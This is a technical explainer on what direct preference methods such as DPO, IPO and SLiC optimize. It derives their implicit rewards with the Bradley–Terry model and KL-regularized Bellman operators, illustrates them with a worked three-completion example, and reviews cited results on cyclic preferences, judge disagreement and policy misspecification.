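# What direct preference methods optimize: an analysis with regularized Bellman operators

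## Preference losses, language models as decision processes, and Bellman operators

Direct preference methods train a language model on pairs of answers where a judge has marked the better one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They use comparisons after that because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one.

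The older way of using comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a second network, the reward model, so that its scores agree with the comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make the language model produce answers with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss on the pairs can replace both stages. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that it took people until about the fall of 2023 to find the right data and settings, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted much more research. Lambert now places DPO among several interchangeable optimizers in longer training pipelines and calls the family "direct alignment algorithms".

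DPO does not train a separate reward model, but under assumptions set out below, the minimizer of its loss is the model that RLHF would reach with a particular reward and penalty. Anyone with the trained model can compute that reward from its probabilities. Variants of DPO also correspond to rewards and penalties, though often different ones, and the change is sometimes easy to miss. Deriving these correspondences takes some algebra on preference losses and the theory of regularized Markov decision processes, which treats writing a text as a series of decisions.

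### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

We write x for a prompt and y for a completion, the whole text a model produces in reply. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two completions, the winner y_w and the loser y_l. In the standard procedure, the fine-tuned model generates both completions and human labelers choose between them.

To get from choices to a reward, one needs a model of how the choices come about. RLHF and DPO both use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rate sports teams from their match results. Each completion has a hidden reward R(x, y), and the probability that a judge picks y₁ over y₂ is

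P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)] = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two completions with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of ln 4, about 1.39, makes the better one win four times in five. The model thus has a definite unit: a reward difference is the logarithm of the odds of winning.

Choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two completions' rewards. Adding the same number to the reward of every completion of a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, even if that number differs from prompt to prompt, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the reward for any prompt.

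Maximum likelihood gives a reward model's training loss, which for each pair is −ln σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)). This loss falls as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's.

### The penalized objective and its solution

In the second stage of RLHF the developer looks for a policy, π, with high reward. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here it means the language model itself, seen as a distribution over next tokens and so over whole completions. Maximizing the reward alone would be a mistake. A learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it has seen, and an unrestrained policy would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts:

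J(π) = E_π[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two policies, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. β scales the penalty for departing from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarization task.

This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms of J under one expectation, and the quantity to maximize is β times the expected value of ln[π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / π(y|x)]. The numerator resembles a probability distribution over completions except that it does not sum to one. Dividing by its sum repairs that:

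π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β).

Physicists call Z(x) a partition function. With these definitions the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the unique maximum is at π = π*. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states this identity for any policy and any choice of outcome, whether a whole response or a single token. Unlike the formula for π* alone, the identity also gives how far any other policy's objective value falls below the maximum, which is exactly β times that policy's KL divergence from π*.

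The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each completion by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Rewards change the probabilities sharply when β is small, while the policy stays very close to the reference when β is large, which is why people also call β a temperature. A completion with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

Developers can't use the formula as it stands because Z(x) is a sum over all completions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens.

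### The running example

We can compute every quantity by hand in an example with three completions. There is one prompt, and β = 1. The first token is either S, which ends the text, or "a". After "a" comes "b" or "c", and either one ends the text. The possible completions are therefore S, with length 1, and ab and ac, with length 2. The reference policy gives each available token probability 1/2. The completion ab has reward ln 4, and the other two have reward 0.

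| Completion | Length | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/7 | −0.56 |
| ab | 2 | 1/4 | ln 4 | 1 | 4/7 | 0.83 |
| ac | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/7 | −0.56 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 7/4, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal policy. S and ac have the same reward, so the optimal policy multiplies both of their reference probabilities by 4/7, regardless of their lengths, and S remains twice as likely as ac.

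The reference policy has an average reward of 0.35 and no penalty, so J is 0.35. A policy that always writes ab has the maximum average reward, ln 4, but its penalty is also ln 4 because it raises the probability of ab from 1/4 to 1, so J is 0. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.79 and a penalty of 0.23, so J is 0.56, which is ln Z.

### From the solution to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the formula for π* and solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

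R(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

The first term needs only the log-probabilities that two language models assign to one completion, and each is the sum of the completion's token log-probabilities. The second term, β ln Z(x), is intractable, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so this term cancels. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is therefore the logistic function of β times the difference of two log-ratios.

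DPO puts the trainable policy π in the place of π* and fits it to the observed choices by maximum likelihood. The loss for one pair is

−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This is the reward model's loss from before, with the reward replaced by β times the log-ratio, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. In the example, the implicit reward is 0.83 for ab and −0.56 for the other two, which is ln Z = 0.56 below the true reward in every row. The gap between ab and S is still ln 4, so the trained policy implies the correct probability, 4/5, that ab beats S.

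Training on a pair raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with weight σ(implicit reward of the loser minus implicit reward of the winner). At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 1/2. The weight approaches zero for pairs that the policy ranks correctly by a wide margin and one for pairs that it ranks incorrectly by a wide margin.

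The equivalence with RLHF is exact, but only for exact minimizers. It also requires that the reference give every completion a positive probability, that the pairs connect all the completions that matter, that the network be flexible enough to represent π*, and that the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) tested the last condition on a problem with three options, with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. The better option won all 10,000 simulated comparisons, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the worse one would sometimes win. DPO settled on a biased policy, while two methods that used the reward values directly reached the correct one.

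Other direct preference methods use a different function where DPO has the logistic loss: IPO uses a squared loss and SLiC a hinge loss.

### Text generation as a decision process

So far we have treated a completion as a single choice, but language models generate text one token at a time. Many questions about a trained model concern single tokens, such as which word was responsible for the reward or how promising a half-finished answer is. To ask these questions, we need a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. An MDP consists of states, the actions available in them, a rule that gives the next state, a reward for each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies rewards once for every step of delay.

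*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the token-level MDP, in which a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far and an action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic, because the next state is the current one with the chosen token appended. A special end token closes the text. Proofs are easier if every text is formally infinite, and *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) achieves this by sending the end token to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves.

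When the reward is for the whole completion, the last token receives it and every earlier token receives zero. The discount factor γ is 1, because a lower value would make the return from an answer depend on its length. With γ = 0.99, for example, the reward for a 500-token answer would be discounted to less than one percent of its nominal value at the prompt.

The probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios. The penalty can therefore be applied as each token is generated. The sum of rewards minus these penalties, averaged over texts sampled from the policy, is the same J(π) as before.

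### Bellman operators

In an MDP, the value of an action depends on what happens afterward. Bellman operators account for this by expressing the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it.

Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state, perhaps only a guess. For a state s, an action a and the resulting state s′, define

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ v(s′),

the immediate reward plus the discounted value of where the action leads. The Bellman evaluation operator for a policy π replaces v(s) by the average of q(s, a) over the actions that π would take:

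(B_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) q(s, a).

The Bellman optimality operator takes the best action in place of the average one:

(B v)(s) = max_a q(s, a).

Either replacement is called a backup because it carries value from later states back to earlier ones. A fixed point is a function that the operator leaves unchanged. The fixed point of B_π is the value function of π, which gives the expected total reward from each state. The fixed point of B is the optimal value function, and a policy that always takes the action with the highest q is then optimal.

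For γ below 1, a contraction argument proves that a fixed point exists and is unique. Applying one backup to each of two guesses v₁ and v₂ reduces their largest difference across states to at most γ times its previous value. With γ = 0.9, 44 backups reduce any initial difference to less than one percent of its original size. Repeated backups from every starting guess therefore converge to the same function, which is the only fixed point. The general result is Banach's fixed-point theorem.

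### Subtracting a penalty from the backup

The optimality operator above has no place for a reference policy, and its hard maximum puts all the probability on one action. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, changed one thing. They took a strongly convex function Ω of the action probabilities, called the regularizer, and subtracted it inside the backup. ("Strongly convex" means that the function curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount.) Maximizing over policies then gives the regularized Bellman optimality operator:

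(B_Ω v)(s) = max over π of [ Σ_a π(a|s) q(s, a) − Ω(π(·|s)) ] = Ω*(q(s, ·)).

The function Ω* on the right is the convex conjugate, or Legendre–Fenchel transform, of Ω. It takes the q values at a state and returns a smoothed version of their maximum.

Because Ω is strongly convex, exactly one distribution attains the maximum, and it equals the gradient of Ω*. If q(s, a) increases by a small amount ε and the maximizing distribution is held fixed, the bracket grows by ε times the probability of a. Readjusting the distribution adds only a term of order ε², because the bracket is flat at its maximum. The derivative of Ω* with respect to q(s, a) is therefore the optimal probability of a. So Ω* gives the value of the state, and its gradient gives the optimal policy.

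Geist and colleagues proved that the standard properties of Bellman operators still hold with regularization. Raising the values of later states never lowers the backup, and both the evaluation and the optimality operator shrink differences between value functions by the factor γ. For the evaluation operator, this follows immediately because Ω does not depend on v and cancels when we subtract two backups. The regularized optimal value function is the unique fixed point of B_Ω. The gradient of Ω* at that fixed point gives the unique optimal policy, which is at least as good as any other from every state.

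The abstract recipe becomes concrete once one picks Ω. Negative entropy, β Σ_a π(a) ln π(a), rewards a policy for spreading its probability. Its conjugate is the log-sum-exp function,

Ω*(q) = β ln Σ_a exp(q(a)/β),

and the gradient is the softmax, in which the probability of a is proportional to exp(q(a)/β).

For RLHF and DPO the regularizer is the KL penalty, β Σ_a π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)]. To find its conjugate, maximize Σ_a π(a) {q(a) − β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)]} over probabilities that sum to one. Setting derivatives to zero shows that the expression in braces must take the same value for every action. Call that value V. Then π(a) = π_ref(a) exp((q(a) − V)/β), and because the probabilities sum to one,

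V = Ω*(q) = β ln Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(q(a)/β).

This is the logarithm of a mean weighted by the reference policy. It has the same form as β ln Z(x), and the policy has the same form as π*, because the problem is the same except that the choice is now among tokens instead of completions.

Suppose two tokens have q values ln 4 and 0, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities. The hard maximum is 1.39 and the plain average is 0.69. The reference-weighted formula gives ln 2.5, or 0.92, which lies between the two. This value approaches the maximum as β falls to zero and the average as β grows. Log-sum-exp gives ln 5, or 1.61, which is above the maximum because the entropy term adds a bonus for randomness.

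Both formulas are used for the same problem. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues adds β ln π_ref(a|s) to the value of each token and then applies log-sum-exp, while Clavier and colleagues use π_ref as a weight inside the sum. The two formulas give the same state values and optimal policy, but their token values differ by β ln π_ref(a|s), which matters when comparing token values across papers.

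Other regularizers yield other conjugates and other optimal policies.

### Why a maximum length replaces contraction

The theorems of Geist and colleagues assume γ below 1, but the token-level MDP has γ = 1, where the backup is no longer a contraction. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) shows how contraction depends on γ for a related operator, which averages backups over one, two and more steps with weights set by a parameter λ. Its contraction factor is γ(1 − λ)/(1 − λγ), which equals 1 for every λ below 1 when γ = 1.

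Without a discount, the Bellman operator of a general MDP may have many fixed points or none. Consider a state that always leads back to itself. If the reward is 0, a backup returns the value it was given, so every number is a fixed point. If each pass earns a reward of 1, the backup adds 1 to that value, so there is no fixed point.

Each token makes the text longer, so text generation can never return to an earlier state, and its states form a tree. Developers also cap the length of a completion at some maximum, T_max. Together, these facts guarantee a unique fixed point without contraction. Suppose the value of whatever follows a finished text is set to 0, and all other values start as arbitrary guesses. After one backup, the value is correct for every text with room for only one more token. After two backups, it is correct wherever there is room for two, and after T_max backups, it is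 correct at the prompt as well. The result doesn't depend on the initial guesses. Backups leave a fixed point unchanged, so the only possible fixed point is this result.

Clavier and colleagues apply the same idea to the discount, which they set to 0 when the action is the end token or the text has reached its length limit, and to γ otherwise. They note that γ can then safely be 1, and they prove that the KL-regularized Bellman equation has a unique solution with a unique optimal policy. Problems with a fixed horizon usually need a policy that depends on the number of steps left. Here the length of the text determines how many steps remain before the limit, so one policy works for every step.

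With γ = 1 and deterministic transitions, the KL-regularized equation also simplifies. Divide it by β and exponentiate, and the value of a state obeys

exp(V(s)/β) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) exp(V(s′)/β).

The equation no longer contains a logarithm, and one can substitute it into itself until the text ends. The result is that V(s) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(remaining reward/β) over texts sampled from the reference policy starting at s. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this result in *Q♯* and credit it to earlier work. At the prompt x, the average is Z(x), so the partition function that cancels from the DPO loss determines the prompt's value, V(x) = β ln Z(x).

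The running example needs two backups. After "a", token b leads to the reward ln 4 and token c to 0, so the value of that state is ln(½ · 4 + ½ · 1) = ln 2.5, and the optimal policy chooses b with probability 4/5. At the prompt, "a" has value ln 2.5 and S has value 0, so the prompt's value is ln(½ · 2.5 + ½ · 1) = ln 1.75, which is ln Z, and the optimal policy chooses "a" with probability 5/7. Multiplying these probabilities along each branch gives 4/7 for ab, 1/7 for ac and 2/7 for S, the same policy as in the table.

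Zhou and colleagues criticize two earlier methods for steering a language model because the methods use the reference policy's ordinary expected reward, which does not in general solve the penalized problem. In the example, the reference policy's expected reward after the first token "a" is ½ ln 4. Scoring "a" by this value gives it a probability of 2/3 instead of the optimal 5/7, and gives ab a probability of 8/15 instead of 4/7.

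## Finding the sequence-level objective from the loss

The derivation of DPO used the logistic function only to turn a reward difference into a probability. Replacing it with another function gives a different direct preference method, in which the optimal policy keeps the same form and β ln Z(x) still cancels. To find the objective behind such a loss, we first work out which reward the preferences imply, which depends on the loss, and then which policy that reward produces, which depends on the operator.

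Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, derived the whole family at once by treating reward learning as binary classification. The two completions are the input, the judge's choice is the label, and the reward difference is the prediction. Statisticians have studied losses for this problem for decades, and each one becomes a preference method when β times the difference of log-ratios replaces the reward difference. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, write the general loss for a pair as

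h( β ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

where the link loss h(z) is −ln σ(z) for DPO, (1/2 − z)² for IPO (identity preference optimization) and max(0, 1 − z) for SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The original SLiC also has a supervised term, which this form leaves out.

### From choices to a reward

Take one pair of completions and suppose that judges prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p. Write z for the reward difference R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂). A fraction p of the labels contributes h(z) to the loss and the rest contributes h(−z), so the expected loss is

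L(z) = p h(z) + (1 − p) h(−z).

The z that minimizes L is the reward difference that p implies under this loss. For DPO, the derivative is zero when p(1 − σ(z)) = (1 − p)σ(z), so σ(z) = p and z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference.

For IPO, expanding the squares gives L(z) = (z − (p − 1/2))² plus a constant, so the minimizer is p − 1/2. For SLiC, the hinge loss gives L(z) = 1 + (1 − 2p)z for z between −1 and 1. If p is above 1/2, L falls until z = 1, then rises with slope 1 − p. The minimizer is therefore 1 for every p between 1/2 and 1, and −1 for every p between 0 and 1/2, so SLiC's reward depends on which completion the majority prefers but not on the size of the majority.

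With p = 0.9, the inferred difference is 2.20 for DPO, 0.4 for IPO and 1 for SLiC. The same calculation works for three other losses that, according to Tang and colleagues, had no preference method of their own.

| Loss | h(z) | Inferred difference | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −ln σ(z) | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Squared (IPO) | (1/2 − z)² | p − 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
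| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | ±1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | 2p − 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp z)² | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

Two losses can have the same minimizer and still train a model differently. The Savage loss is nearly flat for pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, so mislabeled pairs affect training less than they do with DPO.

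A usable h should at least give L a minimizer with the same sign as p − 1/2. The slope of L at z = 0 is (2p − 1)h′(0). If h′(0) < 0, this slope is negative exactly when p > 1/2, and for a convex h the minimizer is then positive. Tang and colleagues require h′(0) < 0 for this reason.

The scale of the inferred reward matters because β divides it later. Tang and colleagues write IPO's loss as (z − 1)², whose minimizer is 2p − 1, twice the value above. Their IPO with a given β is therefore equivalent to Grinsztajn and colleagues' IPO with half that β, and copying β from one paper into code based on the other changes the policy. DPO and IPO also differ in scale. When p is close to 1/2, the log-odds are about 4(p − 1/2), so DPO's reward difference is about four times IPO's. It is 5.5 times as large at p = 0.9 and 9.4 times at p = 0.99. IPO should therefore need a β several times smaller. In Grinsztajn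 and colleagues' experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, the best β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO.

### From the reward to a policy

The second step uses the optimality operator, T_R, which Grinsztajn and colleagues define as mapping a policy π to the policy proportional to π(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β). The resulting policy is optimal for the reward R with a KL penalty relative to π. Applying T_R to the reference policy gives the optimal policy from the previous section.

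In the running example, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer ab to S with probability 4/5, ab to ac with probability 4/5, and S to ac with probability 1/2. DPO infers reward differences of ln 4, ln 4 and 0 for these pairs. If the rewards of S and ac are set to zero, T_R gives S probability 2/7, ab 4/7 and ac 1/7, as before. From the same preferences, IPO infers a reward of 0.3 for ab, and SLiC infers 1. With β = 1 throughout, the policies are as follows.

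| Completion | Reference | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| ac | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Lowering β to 0.22 for IPO and 0.72 for SLiC reproduces DPO's column exactly, but only because the example has two levels of reward. With three or more levels, the losses also space the rewards differently, and in general no choice of β corrects for that.

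In IPO's column, S is still more likely than ab, although judges prefer ab four times in five. This is because the preferences determine how far the policy should move from the reference, and the reference favored S. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the same point about single labeled pairs. For each pair, IPO's target for ln[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] is the reference policy's value plus a fixed margin, 1/(2β) in the notation used here. If the reference gives the loser 100 times the winner's probability and β is 0.2, the margin is 2.5, and a policy that meets the target exactly still makes the loser about eight times as likely as the winner.

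Minimizing the loss over policies gives the same answer as fitting a reward and then applying T_R. Every policy that gives positive probability to the same completions as the reference equals T_R π_ref when R is its implicit reward, and it has the same loss as that reward, so the minimizers correspond. Tang and colleagues prove this for the whole family. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, proves it for DPO, assuming that a minimizer exists but not that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model.

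### What "optimize" means for a direct preference method

Direct preference training on a fixed dataset fits a reward to the judges' choices and, unlike RLHF, never scores a text that the model has just written. Each candidate reward is a log-ratio of policies, so its optimal policy is already known. Finding the best-fitting reward therefore also gives a policy that maximizes J for that reward.

Before the loss reaches its minimum, the policy may have a lower J than the reference policy, and the penalty works differently from the KL penalty in J. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around the reference policy, where the difference of log-ratios, ρ, is zero. The linear term increases ρ for each winner, and the quadratic term, proportional to β²ρ², limits the increase. The quadratic term is averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The gradient of the KL penalty in J has a similar form but is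 averaged over completions that the current policy generates. In a small example with mixtures of Gaussian distributions, Tang and colleagues found that the dataset version had local minima far from the reference, so lowering it need not reduce the KL divergence. How much this matters for a language model depends on which completions the data cover.

### Labels that always agree

The reward difference that DPO infers, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), has no upper limit. If every judge prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss keeps falling as z grows, and no finite reward minimizes it. Azar and colleagues work out the effect on the policy. The optimal ratio π(y₂|x)/π(y₁|x) is the reference ratio times exp(−z/β), which goes to zero as z goes to infinity for any β, so the penalty that should keep the policy near the reference has no effect in the limit.

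Small datasets often produce perfect agreement. If the true p is 0.8 and three judges label the pair, they all agree with probability 0.52. If only one judge labels it, as is common, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1. Agreement was also perfect in the three-option test by Clavier and colleagues in the previous section, where the better option won every comparison.

Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three completions, labeling each pair once in a consistent order and running 18,000 steps of gradient descent. For every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always chose the top completion. A completion that never wins loses all its probability. This may be the more common problem with real data, since many completions appear in only one or two pairs.

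IPO grew out of this criticism. Its inferred difference for a single pair can't exceed 1/2, so the penalty always affects the solution. With two completions, a uniform reference and judges who always prefer y₁, the optimal probability of y₁ is σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.99 for β = 0.1. DPO gives 1 in both cases. In the running example with β = 1, if judges always preferred ab to the other two completions, IPO would raise the probability of ab only from 0.31 to 0.35. The hinge loss is flat beyond z = 1, so training that starts at the reference stops once z reaches 1.

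DPO's behavior may not be a mistake. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are the true reward difference, and a completion that wins 99.9% of the time is much better than one that wins 99% of the time. The step from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than the step from 50% to 90%. Azar and colleagues doubt that anyone wants to value the last fraction of a percent so highly. Tang and colleagues are less concerned. They say that preferences among real responses are almost never deterministic, and that the logistic loss then behaves reasonably well. This addresses the worry about true preferences better than the worry about pairs with a single label, where DPO depends on other restraints, such as early stopping. Azar and colleagues suggest that the reward model provides a similar restraint in standard RLHF, because in practice it underfits and so never reaches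 the infinite rewards that the labels imply.

### When no single reward fits the preferences

So far each pair has had its own z. A reward assigns one number to each completion, so the reward difference between y₁ and y₃ must equal the difference between y₁ and y₂ plus the difference between y₂ and y₃. Preferences need not satisfy this constraint.

Suppose judges prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, each with probability 0.9. The log-odds around this triangle sum to 3 ln 9, or about 6.59, but they would sum to zero if they were differences in reward. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call this sum the curl and define the "triangle-curl" of a set of preferences as the average squared curl over random triples of completions. They prove that the triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model.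 Preferences that rank the completions clearly can still have a nonzero curl. If y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₁ beats y₃, each with probability 0.8, the curl is ln 4.

A larger network doesn't remove the misfit. Wills and colleagues bound the smallest achievable excess of DPO's loss over the ideal by the sum of a term for the network's limitations and a term for the triangle-curl. More capacity can make the first term arbitrarily small but doesn't change the second. When the preferences and scores are bounded, they also prove a lower bound on the excess that is proportional to the triangle-curl, so the misfit increases the loss.

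When no reward can match all the differences, the minimizer is a compromise among pairs that depends on how often each pair occurs. In the cyclic example, with equal numbers of each pair, DPO's best reward is the same for all three completions and the policy stays at the reference. Without the comparisons of y₃ with y₁, DPO fits the other two pairs perfectly and gives y₁ a reward 4.39 higher than y₃'s, even though nine judges in ten would choose y₃ over y₁.

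Suppose instead that each pair consists of two independent draws from a distribution μ over completions. Setting the derivative of the expected DPO loss with respect to R(x, y) to zero gives

Σ_y′ μ(y′|x) σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)) = Σ_y′ μ(y′|x) P(y beats y′).

The right side is how often y wins against a random draw from μ, which voting theorists call its normalized Borda count. The left side is the win rate that the reward predicts, and it grows with R(x, y), so DPO's implicit reward ranks completions by their average win rate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this by adapting an earlier result. The same calculation for IPO has no σ, so the reward equals the average win rate up to a constant. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes IPO's objective as the win rate against μ minus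 the KL penalty. Under this kind of sampling, the two methods' implicit rewards rank completions the same way and differ only in their spacing, and μ is part of both objectives.

IPO can depend on the sampling even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In a modified version of the running example, ab has reward 2 ln 4, S has ln 4 and ac has 0. Then ab beats S with probability 0.8, S beats ac with probability 0.8, and ab beats ac with probability 0.94. The log-odds for the first two pairs sum to the log-odds for the third, so DPO recovers the rewards from any set of pairs that connects the three completions. IPO's differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.44, and the first two sum to 0.6 rather than 0.44.

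| Pairs in the data | IPO's difference, ab over S | IPO's difference, S over ac |
|---|---|---|
| ab–S and S–ac | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ab–ac and S–ac | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| All three equally | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With β = 0.1, the first dataset multiplies the odds of ab against S by 20 and the second multiplies them by 4.

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on four completions with partly cyclic preferences. The fourth beats each of the others with probability 0.75. The first beats the second with probability 0.99 but loses to the third and fourth. With β = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth completion and DPO chose the first, which they attributed to the extreme 0.99 preference. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth completion has the highest average win rate against a uniform draw, so the exact minimizer of DPO's loss under uniform sampling also ranks it first. Either the sampling was uneven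 or training stopped short of the minimum. Uneven sampling could produce DPO's choice. For example, if the data compared the fourth completion only with the second, and the second with the first, DPO would give the first an implicit reward 3.5 higher than the fourth's.

Disagreement among judges is a more ordinary source of misfit. Each judge may follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, but a mixture of several judges usually doesn't. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, half of the judges give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two split the rest equally, DPO also ranks the second response highest. If the third response makes up 4% instead, DPO ranks the first response above the second. These are the results with infinitely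 many labels, so more data would not change them.

Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in survey data. They estimated a reward for each of three political groups from 5,101 Americans' answers to a question about buying an electric vehicle. "Not too likely" had the highest average win rate against uniformly drawn alternatives, although every group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A modest change in the distribution of alternatives changed which answer had the highest win rate. They also prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels, so a different h would not solve this problem.

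### Rewards that the policy cannot express

Even when a single reward fits the preferences perfectly, the network may be unable to represent its optimal policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe DPO as a projection. The implicit rewards that a network can produce form a surface in the space of all rewards, and DPO finds the point on it whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by a sum of KL divergences, one for each pair of completions, weighted by how often that pair occurs. If the true reward is on the surface, the weights don't matter. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and completions, so the true reward is usually not on the surface, and the weights then affect which point DPO finds.

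Their counterexample has three responses, with rewards 3, 2 and 1, and a uniform reference. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising θ therefore makes the second response more likely and the first less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the second and third responses, and judges prefer the second with a log-odds of 1. DPO then sets βθ to about 1. With β = 1, the probability of the first response falls from 0.33 to 0.09, that of the second rises from 0.33 to 0.67, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Comparisons between the first two responses would have made θ negative and raised the average reward.

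The judges here follow the Bradley–Terry model, labels are unlimited, and the loss is at its minimum, so neither the data nor the optimizer caused the problem. RLHF with the correct reward and the same one-parameter policy could not have lowered the average reward, because keeping the reference policy was always an option.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each completion in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to directions in reward space that would not change the RLHF solution, at least for small moves away from the reference. The added numbers can then represent the part of the reward that the policy cannot. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3%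 with AuxDPO. With training on questions from the benchmark itself, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. These gains fit the theory but don't establish that they arise for the reason it gives, since the added numbers also change how the model fits noisy labels.

### Whether the choice of loss matters in practice

Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with all six losses in the table above, over a range of β, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge the results. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Although the inferred rewards are far apart, the peaks were about equally high and came at similar KL divergences. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly nearer 10 for the rest. In a second evaluation, with a different model as the judge, the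 choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues extended the comparison to methods outside this family in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025; presented at ICML 2026). Published methods differ in so many details that claims that one is better are hard to check, so they trained eight of them with the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, and added a β to the two that lacked one. They searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method.

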